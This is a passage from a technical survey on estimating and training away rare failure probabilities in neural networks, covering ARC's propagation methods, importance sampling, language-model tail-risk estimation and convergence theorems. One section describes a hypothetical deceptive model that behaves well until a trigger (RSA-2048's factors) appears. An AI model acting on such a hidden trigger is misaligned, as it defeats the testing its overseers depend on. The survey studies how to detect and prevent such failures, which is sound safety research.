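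| Squares in the sum | True p | Matched Gaussian | With third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

With 100 terms, the Gaussian estimate is still eight times too small. The correction helps, but not enough when the estimate is far off. In the original X² example with the threshold at 16, the correction raises the estimate only to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

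### Wide random networks

ARC's recent results come from networks where these approximations work well. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reoriented its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling reveals. The 2026 paper does this for networks with random weights. It tracks cumulants up to order K, so covariance propagation is the case K = 2.

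The task is to estimate the average output of a given network from its weights when the input is drawn from a standard Gaussian. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a small enough target error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the width. The speed-up is an average over random weights and holds when n is large. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four.

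These results depend on computing each activation's variance accurately. In a wide random network, two different activations are only weakly correlated, so a rough formula for their covariance causes little error. The same formula causes a large error in an activation's own variance, and that error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the more careful variance calculation, together with a smaller refinement, the method no longer matched sampling.

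They also tested small probabilities on 205 random networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers, replacing the next activation function with a test of whether its input exceeded 3. Tracking cumulants up to the third order took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times below what that many samples can detect, the relative error was under 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to do as well. The method outperformed every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit, or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸. For even smaller probabilities, no method did much better than always answering 0.

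One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the number being tested, then assumed the number was Gaussian. This method performed about as well as propagating the mean and variance from the weights, so most of the error came from assuming a Gaussian shape, as in the X² example, rather than from errors in the mean or variance.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network on a propagated estimate, but of an ordinary loss. A student network of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Over 256 training steps, covariance propagation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with 36 samples per step, which took a similar amount of computation. They suggest two reasons. First, the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training changes the weights. Second, its errors come from bias and can add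 up over many steps, whereas independent sampling errors partly cancel.

Depth is another weakness of the method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. With eight hidden layers of width 256 and K = 4, their method had already started to do worse than sampling.

ARC then ran a public contest on random networks of the same width with 32 hidden layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled from other entrants' write-ups, reports that propagating two moments gave about 40 times the mean squared error of plain sampling. Tracking third cumulants barely helped at that depth. Errors accumulate across layers, and many come from activations near zero, where the ReLU bends. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, by another entrant, reports that plain sampling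 beat the entrant's own analytic estimator by a factor of 4.4. The contest doesn't rule out a better propagation method, because it scored average outputs rather than tail probabilities and its top entrants published nothing. But a method that can't estimate a deep network's average output is unlikely to estimate its tail probabilities accurately.

### Training networks to make fewer errors

The most direct test of these gradients is in Gabriel Wu's thesis. Wu trained recurrent networks to read n numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and output the position of the largest but one. Each network read one number at a time and updated its d hidden units after each. A run failed if the network chose the wrong position, and the aim was to raise accuracy, 1 − p. Every network had fewer than 100 parameters, too few to solve the task perfectly.

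For lists of three numbers, Wu could compute the accuracy exactly because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. With three hidden units, the network has nine ReLUs in all, each on or off, so it has at most 512 linear pieces. Multiplying by the six ways to choose the largest and second-largest inputs gives at most 3,072 regions. The part of each region where the network answers correctly is a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin. The cone cuts a polygon out of the unit sphere, and Girard's theorem gives the polygon's area from its angles. The accuracy is the total area of these polygons divided by the area of the sphere. The angles change smoothly with the weights, so the accuracy has a useful exact gradient.

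Wu first trained five networks with cross-entropy until they stopped improving and kept the most accurate. Further training on the exact accuracy raised that network's accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, which removed about a tenth of the errors. Training instead on a sigmoid of the margin, one of the smoothing methods described earlier, raised accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.58 for the exact accuracy. What Wu calls the hook loss, which penalises any margin below a fixed value, gave no improvement. Training was unstable even with the exact gradient. Accuracy fell to 83.1% soon after the peak and took a while to recover.

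The exact calculation doesn't extend to longer lists, because Girard's theorem applies only in three dimensions and the number of pieces grows exponentially. For these, Wu used a variant of covariance propagation that represents the inputs as a mixture of Gaussians. At each ReLU, the algorithm splits every Gaussian in two, one part for inputs that switch the unit on and one for inputs that switch it off. It then replaces each part with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. To limit their number, it keeps only the 10,000 most probable parts.

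Splitting preserves more of the distribution's shape than a single Gaussian can. In the running example with a ReLU, it would raise the estimate of p from 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, although the true value is still about 1,200 times higher.

Wu compared the losses on 16 networks, with lists of 4, 5, 6 or 8 numbers and 3 to 6 hidden units. Each network again started from its cross-entropy version. The sigmoid loss usually gave the highest accuracy, and the propagated estimate sometimes beat it. Both usually improved on cross-entropy, while the hook loss usually made the network worse. The sigmoid loss had the advantage of 500 training steps, each with about a million fresh samples, while the propagated estimate had 250 steps.

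The propagated estimate did best on the network with four inputs and three hidden units, even though it underestimated the accuracy by many percentage points. During training, the true accuracy rose and fell with the estimate. A gradient depends only on how the estimate changes with the weights, so a roughly constant error doesn't harm training.

Wu calls this the first compelling example of such an estimator beating traditional machine learning methods. The result is good evidence that a propagated gradient can improve a network after cross-entropy training has stopped helping. But it can't show whether the method works for rare failures, because errors were common. The smallest network had a 16% error rate, so a batch of a million samples contained about 170,000 errors, and sampling did not have the difficulty that motivates propagation.

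The algorithm would also be likely to miss a one-in-a-million failure, because it drops the least probable parts of the distribution, where such a failure is likely to be. And it relies on the correct answer being defined by simple linear inequalities between the inputs, which is rarely true of a realistic task.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton estimated much smaller probabilities in language models but did not train on the estimates. They used transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight types of random prompt, they picked 256 tokens that the model would output with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model, which is usually too few for plain sampling to produce a given token even once.

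They tried two importance sampling methods. One changes the probability of each prompt token separately, using gradients to favour tokens that make the target output more likely. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on promising prompts, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

They compared these with two methods they call activation extrapolation, which fit a distribution to the model's activations from sampled runs and use it to estimate the tail. Covariance propagation instead computes the distribution from the weights. The simpler method assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score is Gaussian. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each run's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part of any run with the second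 part of any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the Gaussian method. The first importance sampling method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, which is how Wu and Hilton represented plain sampling. It scored this poorly even though they first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which corrects for consistent overestimates or underestimates. This suggests that the Gaussian tail is as much of a problem in trained language models as in simple examples.

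Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it could lead to new ways of training, whereas minimising an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. But quadratic logit decomposition isn't yet a usable loss. Its estimate is the fraction of synthetic runs that produce the target token, which is also a step function, so a developer would have to smooth it before training on it.

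### Can such estimates work for trained models?

ARC itself regards modelling one layer at a time as fundamentally flawed. Its essay gives an example in which the first layer computes a complicated yes/no property of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the property again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. If the property is too complicated for the approximation to capture, the algorithm treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time. If a mismatch counted as a failure, the estimated failure probability would be 50% and the true one would be 0.

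One possible fix is to allow only combinations of activations that some real input could produce. The estimate would then be exact for some distribution of inputs. It could be above zero only if that distribution included a failing input, so the developer would again have to search for failures. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summary quantities, such as moments, without requiring that they correspond to any actual distribution.

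David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the project can succeed. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he asks how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random English words, to write a response of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate "clearly impossible" because a story can reach that ending in so many ways.

Matolcsi also points out that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, p is 8 × 10⁻¹², but if they always occur together, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correct value depends on how often the three properties occur together in the prompts people write.

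ARC responds that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that the three properties go together, that fact is somewhere in its weights. Otherwise, the model can't use the correlation to plan a failure. Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, writes that he still can't explain what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense.

He is more hopeful about using the estimate purely as a training signal. The number then doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as reducing it makes the model safer. He thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful. But training lowers the estimate by any available means, including exploiting its errors, so the estimate would still have to be very reliable.

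The choice of input distribution is another problem. Matolcsi describes a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution a developer can write down today gives those factors a negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of p would be close to zero, and its gradient would be too small to change the model's plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this problem but has no proposed solution.

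ARC accepts that estimating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. It hopes that one can still work for trained networks, because a known process produced them. The estimator could start where training does, by treating the network as random, and then update its estimate as training changes the weights.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction and covers the base case, random networks. The inductive step would update the estimator after each training step. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, but there are far too many to track them all. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which ones matter, but doesn't yet have an algorithm to produce it.

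ARC's optimism also rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any architecture, some method that works from the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling does, on average over random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that this extends to trained networks if the method can also use their training history. They admit that this is a bold claim, since it implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

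*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, notes that Matolcsi's criticism predates much of this progress. The newer results answer his complaint that ARC's methods had never beaten a strong baseline, at least for wide and shallow random networks, but they don't address his main objection, which concerns trained language models. The overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

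## Whether the sampler can keep up as the model changes

The efficiency figures above for importance sampling assume a proposal that suits the current model. Training changes the model at every step, so the proposal must change too. Lam and Meesena prove that optimising a rare-event loss efficiently requires both an efficient gradient estimator and a safe starting point.

Suppose a developer samples the input X in the running example from a normal proposal distribution centred at 4, which suits θ = 0. Estimating p with a 10% relative error takes about 450 runs. If training moves θ to −0.1, failures start at 4.1, and the old proposal needs 2% more runs than a re-centred one. At θ = −2 it needs 6,900 runs, ten times as many as a re-centred one. At θ = −4 it needs 4.1 million, compared with 930. So a proposal can lag a few small steps behind the model without requiring many more runs, but the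 same proposal can't be used throughout training.

Sampling the output Y would avoid the problem here, because θ moves the outputs and leaves the threshold at 4. But with more than one kind of failure, a proposal for outputs also becomes outdated. Suppose a language model produces one kind of harmful reply with probability 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and another with probability 10⁻⁷. The perfect proposal draws the first kind 99% of the time, and a single draw gives p exactly. Suppose training then makes every reply of the first kind a thousand times rarer and doesn't affect the second. The second kind now makes up 91% of the remaining failures but only 1% of the samples from the old proposal, so estimating p with a 10% relative error takes about 8,200 draws.

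### Finding the model and the proposal together

The developer needs a good proposal to train the model, but the best proposal depends on the final model, which doesn't exist until training ends. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes this circularity and shows why a fixed proposal can't resolve it. A fixed proposal has to work for every solution the search might end at, so its worst case can be very bad. In the running example, a developer who expected training to reach θ = −4 might centre the proposal at 8 from the start. At θ = 0, that proposal would need 1.1 million runs, and one centred beyond about 8.3 would be worse than plain sampling.

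Their remedy is to update both at once:

1. Draw a sample from the current proposal and weight it.
2. Use the weighted sample to update θ.
3. Switch to a proposal that would be good if the new θ were the final answer, and repeat.

The third step needs a known rule that gives a good proposal for any θ. In the running example, the rule centres the proposal at 4 − θ. Samples from earlier proposals remain usable because each carries the weight for the proposal that produced it.

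He and his colleagues prove that θ converges to the solution and that, for large n, the error after n samples is approximately normal with variance V/n. The constant V is the same as if the developer had used the final proposal from the beginning.

They tested this by searching for the threshold that a standard normal variable exceeds with a given small probability. In the running example, this means finding the θ at which p equals a chosen tolerance. The table shows the factor by which adaptive importance sampling reduced the variance of the answer after 128,000 samples. The first method re-solves the problem using all samples so far, and the other two take a small step after each sample.

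| Failure probability | Re-solving | Small steps | Small steps, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 5.9 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 271 | 205 | 376 |
| 0.0001 | 1,913 | 3,786 | 2,612 |

At a probability of 0.0001, re-solving gave a threshold typically off by 0.002, compared with 0.08 without importance sampling. But the gain takes time to appear. At a probability of 0.01, the plain small-step method had reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.3 after 500 samples.

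The test is easier than training on a failure probability because it uses only the value of the probability, not its gradient. It is also easier for the two small-step methods because He and colleagues set the step size from the density at the true answer, which a developer wouldn't know.

*Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a known rule by learning the proposal as well. Let G be the gradient from one run and w the importance weight. The mean square of the weighted gradient under the proposal is E_q[w²G²], which equals E[wG²] under the original distribution. The mean of the weighted gradient is the same for every proposal, so minimising E[wG²] also minimises the variance. For common families, such as shifted normals, E[wG²] is convex in the proposal's parameters, so gradient descent can find the best proposal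 for a given θ.

Each iteration of the algorithm updates θ once and the proposal once. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that both converge to their best values, and that the average of the θ values has the smallest variance achievable with any proposal in the family. They also allow linear constraints on θ, which is harder because the best proposal can jump when a different constraint becomes binding.

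In their test, the target was 3.72, the threshold that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.0001. The search started at 7. Over 1,000 repetitions, the adaptive method's estimates settled near the target after about 40,000 steps, while the estimates from two methods without importance sampling were still widely scattered after 200,000.

The test is also less efficient than it could be, because the paper's method applies the importance weight to the whole gradient, including a constant that doesn't depend on failures. This makes a proposal centred near 2 the best choice, and the paper caps the centre at 1.7 to show how the algorithm handles a constraint. With that cap, the proposal reduces the gradient's variance 140-fold. Weighting only the failure term, as He and colleagues do, and centring the proposal at 3.72 would reduce it 2,400-fold. A developer who trains on f + γp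 should likewise compute f from ordinary samples and use the proposal only for p.

Much of this may not carry over to neural networks. Aolaritei and colleagues assume a convex objective with a single minimum and bounded ranges for both θ and the proposal. He and colleagues assume a unique solution. A network's loss is not convex, and developers stop training long before any limit applies. The theorems also give no estimate of how long the proposal takes to become useful, and they assume that the gradient noise stays under control in the meantime. In practice the noise may not, either because the proposal never finds a failure or because it samples part of the failure region too rarely.

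### When the sampler has seen no failures

Aolaritei and colleagues' main algorithm updates its proposal using samples from the original distribution. In the running example, only one in 31,600 of those samples would carry any information about where failures are. Aolaritei and colleagues suggest drawing the samples from another proposal instead, but that proposal would also have to be good, and they leave the idea for later work.

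The cross-entropy method, a standard way to fit a proposal, has the same difficulty. It chooses the proposal that gives the observed failures the highest weighted average log density. If a batch contains no failures, that average is 0 for every proposal, so the method cannot choose between them. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) call this a cold start in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*.

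The usual remedy is to start with an easier definition of failure and tighten it in stages, much as subset simulation does. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that fits a proposal distribution. In each round, the algorithm temporarily treats a fixed share of the runs as failures, choosing those closest to failing, then fits the proposal to them and samples again.

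In the running example with a share of 10% and large batches, the first temporary threshold is 1.28. Runs above it average 1.75, so the next proposal is centred at 1.75. A tenth of that proposal's samples exceed 3.04, which becomes the second threshold, and the proposal's centre moves to 3.32. More than a tenth of the new samples exceed 4, so the third round uses the real threshold. For a threshold of 10, where p is 8 × 10⁻²⁴, the procedure takes only seven rounds.

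The stages need a margin that shrinks gradually as a run gets closer to failing, because a pass/fail result can't rank the passing runs. Each stage also keeps the runs that are closest to failing so far, so the algorithm can discard a region of the input space in the first round and never return to it if the margin there stays large until just before a failure.

Corso and colleagues reduce this risk by learning several proposals at once, each a policy that chooses disturbances step by step. They weight each sample by its original density divided by the average density of all the proposals, which gives a lower variance than dividing by the density of the proposal that produced it. In tests on a controller that balances a pendulum and can fail in more than one way, their estimates were more accurate than those of several baselines.

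Another way to avoid a cold start is to look for the most likely failure directly. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) finds that point by solving an optimisation problem and starts the proposal there. Lorek and colleagues warn that gradient searches of this kind can diverge or miss important regions, even with many starting points. They instead move the proposal to the real threshold in stages, without importance weights, so the first phase only has to reach the failures. A second phase then uses the weights to fit the actual distribution of failures.

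Cold starts should matter most at the beginning of training. Later, the sampler can start from the previous model's proposal, which recently produced failures. But if training removes those failures and leaves others elsewhere, the sampler has to start its search again.

### When the proposal is too narrow

A short calculation shows why a Gaussian proposal needs more than half the original variance, as mentioned earlier. Suppose the proposal in the running example is normal with mean m and variance s². The mean square of one weighted failure is

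∫₄^∞ φ(x)²/q(x) dx.

The numerator is proportional to exp(−x²), and dividing by q multiplies it by exp((x − m)²/(2s²)). For large x, the exponent is close to (1/(2s²) − 1)x². If s² is below ½, the exponent grows with x and the integral is infinite, whatever the mean m is.

The natural way to fit a proposal causes this problem. Lorek and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy method, when fitting a single Gaussian, matches the mean and covariance of the failures. In the running example, the failures have mean 4.23 and variance 0.047, so the fitted variance is less than a tenth of the minimum. Rarer failures cluster more tightly just beyond the threshold, which makes the fitted proposal even narrower.

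In a typical batch of 1,000 runs, this narrow proposal estimates p with about 3% noise, compared with 7% for the proposal centred at 4 with variance 1. But about one batch in 3,000 contains a run above 5.3, and that one run more than doubles the estimate. A test on a few dozen batches would favour the narrow proposal. Training for a million steps would produce hundreds of these spikes, some of them enormous, and each could push the parameters far off course.

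The same thing can happen when a developer reuses samples from an earlier version of the model. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* gives an exact formula for two Gaussian policies with the same mean. If the old policy has standard deviation 1 and the new one σ, the variance of the importance weights is

1/(σ√(2 − σ²)) − 1.

The variance of the importance weights is 0.11 at σ = 1.2 and 2.6 at σ = 1.4, and it becomes infinite at σ = √2, or about 1.41. The old samples are therefore still usable after an update that widens the policy by 40%, but become unreliable at 42%.

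Mixing a share ε of the original distribution into the sampler, called a defensive mixture, caps the weights at 1/ε and so rules out infinite variance. The mean square of a weighted failure is then at most 1/ε times its value under plain sampling. For policies, the mixture combines the distributions of successive policies. The paper proves that, with this mixture, the number of episodes needed to bring the gradient below a tolerance ε′ grows like 1/ε′³, compared with 1/ε′⁴ for the standard method. Earlier proofs of the faster rate assumed that the weights' variance was bounded.

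That guarantee is weak for rare failures. When a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, the narrow proposal in the running example has a relative variance of about 150 per run, which is finite but over 30 times that of the proposal with variance 1. Nearly all of this variance comes from runs so rare that a million samples would probably include none, so the spikes in ordinary batches remain.

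Lorek and colleagues instead keep the proposal from becoming too narrow. They use a mixture of Gaussians and require each component's covariance to exceed half that of the original distribution in every direction. They prove that the estimate's variance is then finite, whatever the shape of the failure region. In the running example, keeping the fitted mean of 4.23 but raising the proposal's variance to just above ½ gives a relative variance of about 2.9 per run. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 300 runs, fewer than the 450 needed with a proposal variance of 1.

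The limit can slow the sampler's search, because wide components make slower progress towards the failures. The algorithm therefore relaxes the limit when the stages stall and restores it before the final fit. Lorek and colleagues report large reductions in variance on a range of benchmarks, including high-dimensional ones with several failure regions. They also stress that a finite variance can still be large. The method assumes Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

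### Proposals for language models

Building a proposal for text is harder because it has to assign a probability to every next token after every possible beginning. The ideal guide would be the probability that a partial reply goes on to fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that computing this probability means summing over every possible continuation. A ten-token reply from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. Before the first token, this probability is p itself, so anyone who could compute it would not need to sample.

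Recent methods use an altered copy of the model as the proposal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues create less safe versions of the model and reweight their outputs (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). On benchmarks for misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. If the same reduction applies at that probability, the 500 samples are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, in which we would expect about one failure at most, so the estimate gives little more than the order of magnitude.

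According to Yang and colleagues, this method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build the proposal, so it can suffer from a cold start. Their own method avoids this problem by making small changes to the model's weights, guided by a differentiable signal that is separate from the pass/fail test and can be informative before any failure occurs. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original. The algorithm adjusts this penalty during the search according to how evenly the importance weights are spread.

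Without the penalty, the search could settle on a few failing replies that are easy to find. The altered model would then fail often but rarely produce the other failing replies, which would get huge weights when they did appear. Ideally, the altered model makes all failing replies more likely by about the same factor.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. One family of events was defined by whether certain tokens appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For these events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation spent building the proposal. A competing method, which changes replies a little at a time, found no failures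 for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error for events with probability below 10⁻⁷ was within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16 in either direction) in 95% of repetitions, averaged over events. Yang and colleagues report this measure because a finite test can easily miss the rare, very large errors that dominate a mean squared error.

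Both papers measure p for a fixed model, and neither trains a model to lower it. An error that multiplies every importance weight by the same factor would be less serious in training than in measuring p, since it wouldn't change the direction of the gradient, but missing some kinds of failure would. The developer would also have to update the proposal as the model changed. One shortcut would be to apply the same alteration to the model's updated weights and refine it from there, but neither paper tests this. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* does learn its proposal during training.

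### The curse of rarity in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a version of the same problem, because the better a car drives, the fewer dangerous situations it provides to learn from. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity" in their 2024 commentary *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They note that safety-critical examples in perception data are often outnumbered by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data can usually handle only ratios below a thousand to one.

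Liu and Feng base their argument on a short theorem. Suppose a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the training data is safety-critical. Assume first that the gradients from all other data average to zero, and second that the mean squared gradient is the same for critical data and the rest. Setting the gradient to zero on all non-critical data then leaves the average unchanged but divides the mean square by 10ʳ. The variance of the ordinary gradient estimate is therefore at least 10ʳ times that of an estimate that uses only critical data. Liu and Feng argue that the second assumption is roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are close to random.

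In the running example, counting only failures, instead of rewarding every pass, also reduced the number of runs needed for the gradient, by a factor of about 1,760. The theorem's factor is 31,600 for the example's failure rate of one in 31,600. The actual factor is smaller because the second assumption doesn't hold, since the squared score averages about 18 among failures and 1 overall.

Discarding uninformative data helps, but the example still needs 3.2 million runs because failures are as rare as before. The theorem compares the variances of two estimates without dividing by the squared gradient, which also shrinks as failures get rarer. If the gradient comes only from failures, the relative error of the better estimate still grows like 1/√p.

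Liu and Feng propose three kinds of remedy. The first is to collect or generate more critical data and train mainly on it. In their earlier work on dense reinforcement learning, they trained only on the safety-critical moments of each drive, which greatly reduced the variance of the gradient. The model they trained controlled the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test, so it served as a proposal. They add that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex traffic, where a scenario involves many vehicles over a long time.

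The second remedy is to build models that generalise and reason well enough to need fewer examples, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. The third is to make dangerous situations less common, for example with formal safety rules or roadside sensors that warn the car of hazards it can't see. But formal rules can make a car drive too defensively, and combining data from extra sensors adds delay and complexity that can make its decisions worse.

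## Whether an accurate gradient is enough for training to converge

Training can fail to converge even when every gradient is accurate. A loss that includes a rare-event penalty can be billions of times steeper at parameters where the model often fails than at the best parameters. Lam and Meesena prove that this can prevent gradient descent from converging even when the gradient is exact. They suggest starting from a model that already fails rarely, however badly it performs otherwise, and improving it from there.

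### Why the penalty makes the loss so steep

In the loss F = f + γp, where p is the failure probability, the penalty weight γ has to be of order 1/p at the best parameters. If γ is much larger, the penalty dominates the ordinary loss and training produces an overcautious model. If γ is much smaller, the penalty has almost no effect. But with γ of order 1/p at the optimum, the penalty is enormous for a model that fails far more often than the optimal one.

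To put numbers on this, the running example needs an ordinary loss. Suppose f = 4 − θ for θ up to 4, so the developer wants the output as high as possible without failures. At the minimum of F the gradients of the two terms cancel. This happens at θ = 0 if γφ(4) = 1, which gives γ = 7,472, within a factor of about four of 1/p. The slope of the loss is then

dF/dθ = γφ(4 − θ) − 1 = exp(4θ − θ²/2) − 1.

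For negative θ, where failures are rarer than at the optimum, the slope is never steeper than −1. At θ = 2, where 2.3% of runs fail, the slope is 402. If the threshold is 10 and γ is adjusted to keep the optimum at θ = 0, the slope halfway to the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

### Overshoot and crawl

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 works well near the optimum, but from θ = 2 the first step takes θ to −38.2. The slope there is −1, so each later step moves θ back by only 0.1, and the return takes about 380 steps. A larger step size doesn't help, because it makes the overshoot and each return step larger by the same factor. With the threshold at 10 and starting from θ = 5, the return would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps.

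A step size of 0.005 would take θ from 2 almost exactly to 0 in one step. With the threshold at 10, the equivalent step size is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. But a network's parameters usually share a step size, so with one this small, the parameters that affect only the ordinary loss would hardly move.

Lam and Meesena prove the point with a two-parameter problem:

F(u, v) = u² + v + exp(λ − u − v), with u and v at least 0.

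λ sets how rare the failures are, p = exp(−u − v), and γ = exp(λ). The optimum is at u = ½ and v = λ − ½, where p = exp(−λ). Training starts at u = λ/4 and v = 0, where p = exp(−λ/4). It has to bring F within a factor of two of its minimum.

When λ = 40, a first step size of at least e⁻²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁹) moves v far past its target. After that, v falls by at most one step size per step, so returning to the target takes about 10 trillion steps. If the step size η is smaller, u takes at least 48 million steps to fall from 10 to below 8, as it must, because each step multiplies it by at least 1 − 2η. The gradients are exact throughout, so better sampling can't help.

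The slow return depends on the shape of the ordinary loss, f. In the running example, f has the same slope everywhere. If f were (θ − 2)²/2 instead, with γ adjusted to keep the optimum at 0, the first step from θ = 2 would overshoot to about −79. But f would be steeper that far from its minimum, so θ would return in about 35 steps. Lam and Meesena prove only that training fails this way on some problems.

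### What the three theorems require

Lam and Meesena call a training method efficient if the total number of samples it needs to succeed grows more slowly than exponentially as failures become exponentially rarer. Success means bringing F, with a chosen probability, within a chosen percentage of its minimum.

Their first theorem says that a safe start and an efficient gradient estimator are enough. A start is safe if its failure probability is no higher than the optimum's, apart from factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. The gradient estimator must be unbiased and meet the earlier definition of an efficient estimator. The theorem further assumes that:

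- f is convex and smooth, and the parameters at which it is small form a bounded region;
- F is convex;
- the slope and curvature of p are at most p times a polynomial in the distance from the minimum of f;
- the starting point isn't exponentially far away.

The proof uses the region where F is at most twice its starting value. Since f is never negative, γp is also at most twice that starting value, which bounds the slope, the curvature and the gradient noise. With a step size and batch size chosen for those bounds, each step probably lowers the loss, which keeps the next step inside the region. If training began from a risky start, the bounds would be exponentially large.

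The second theorem is that without a safe start, some problems take exponentially long under every step-size schedule that never increases, and the two-parameter problem proves this by example.

According to the third theorem, a safe start may not be enough if the gradient estimator is inefficient. Its example is F(x) = x + exp(λ − x), where a larger x is safer. The estimated gradient is exact except in a strip well on the safe side of the optimum. At λ = 40, the true slope in the strip is about 1, but the noise in the estimate at x = 62, inside the strip, is about ±8,100. Depending on the sign of the noise, the next step may send x back to 0, where the slope is around 10¹⁷, or so far out on the safe side that it takes exponentially long to return. Only an exponentially large batch would prevent this.

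In this last result, the safe start that fails depends on the step size. Lam and Meesena find one for each constant step size, but they don't show that the same start fails at every step size.

### Estimating an extreme quantile

The first experiment minimises x + E[max(Z − x, 0)]/(1 − q) to find an extreme quantile, at level q, of a standard normal variable Z. The expectation is the average amount by which Z exceeds x, and its derivative with respect to x is minus the probability that Z exceeds x. Every run used importance sampling that adapted to the current x. A run succeeded if x was within 0.1 of the quantile after 2,000 steps. Runs that started above the quantile succeeded with a well-chosen step size, but runs that started below it failed at every step size tried, unless they started very close to it.

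Starting from 0, x moved too slowly with a step size of 10⁻⁵, overshot to about 5.4 with 10⁻⁴, and went far off the plot with 10⁻³ or more. The overshoot to 5.4 implies a tail probability of about 10⁻⁵, for which the quantile is 4.26. At that probability, returning from 5.4 with a step size of 10⁻⁴ would take more than 10,000 steps. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, the first step covers half a unit, but the slope then falls so quickly that x would reach only about 3.6 after 2,000 steps.

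Lam and Meesena also started from x = 10, which is safe, with and without importance sampling. With importance sampling, x stayed near the quantile. It went off the plot under plain sampling with the same batch size. Plain sampling needed batches 10,000 times larger to be equally stable.

### Portfolios and a small classifier

Two further experiments use financial portfolios. The task in the first was to find the loss that a portfolio of options on ten assets exceeds with probability 10⁻⁵. The correct value is about 382. Each run took 500 training steps with 10 samples per step, and the runs combined five starting values between 0 and 800 with five initial step sizes. With importance sampling, runs that started above 382 reliably came within 10 of the correct value at suitable step sizes, but runs that started at 0 or 200 failed at every step size. Without importance sampling, every combination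 of starting value and step size failed.

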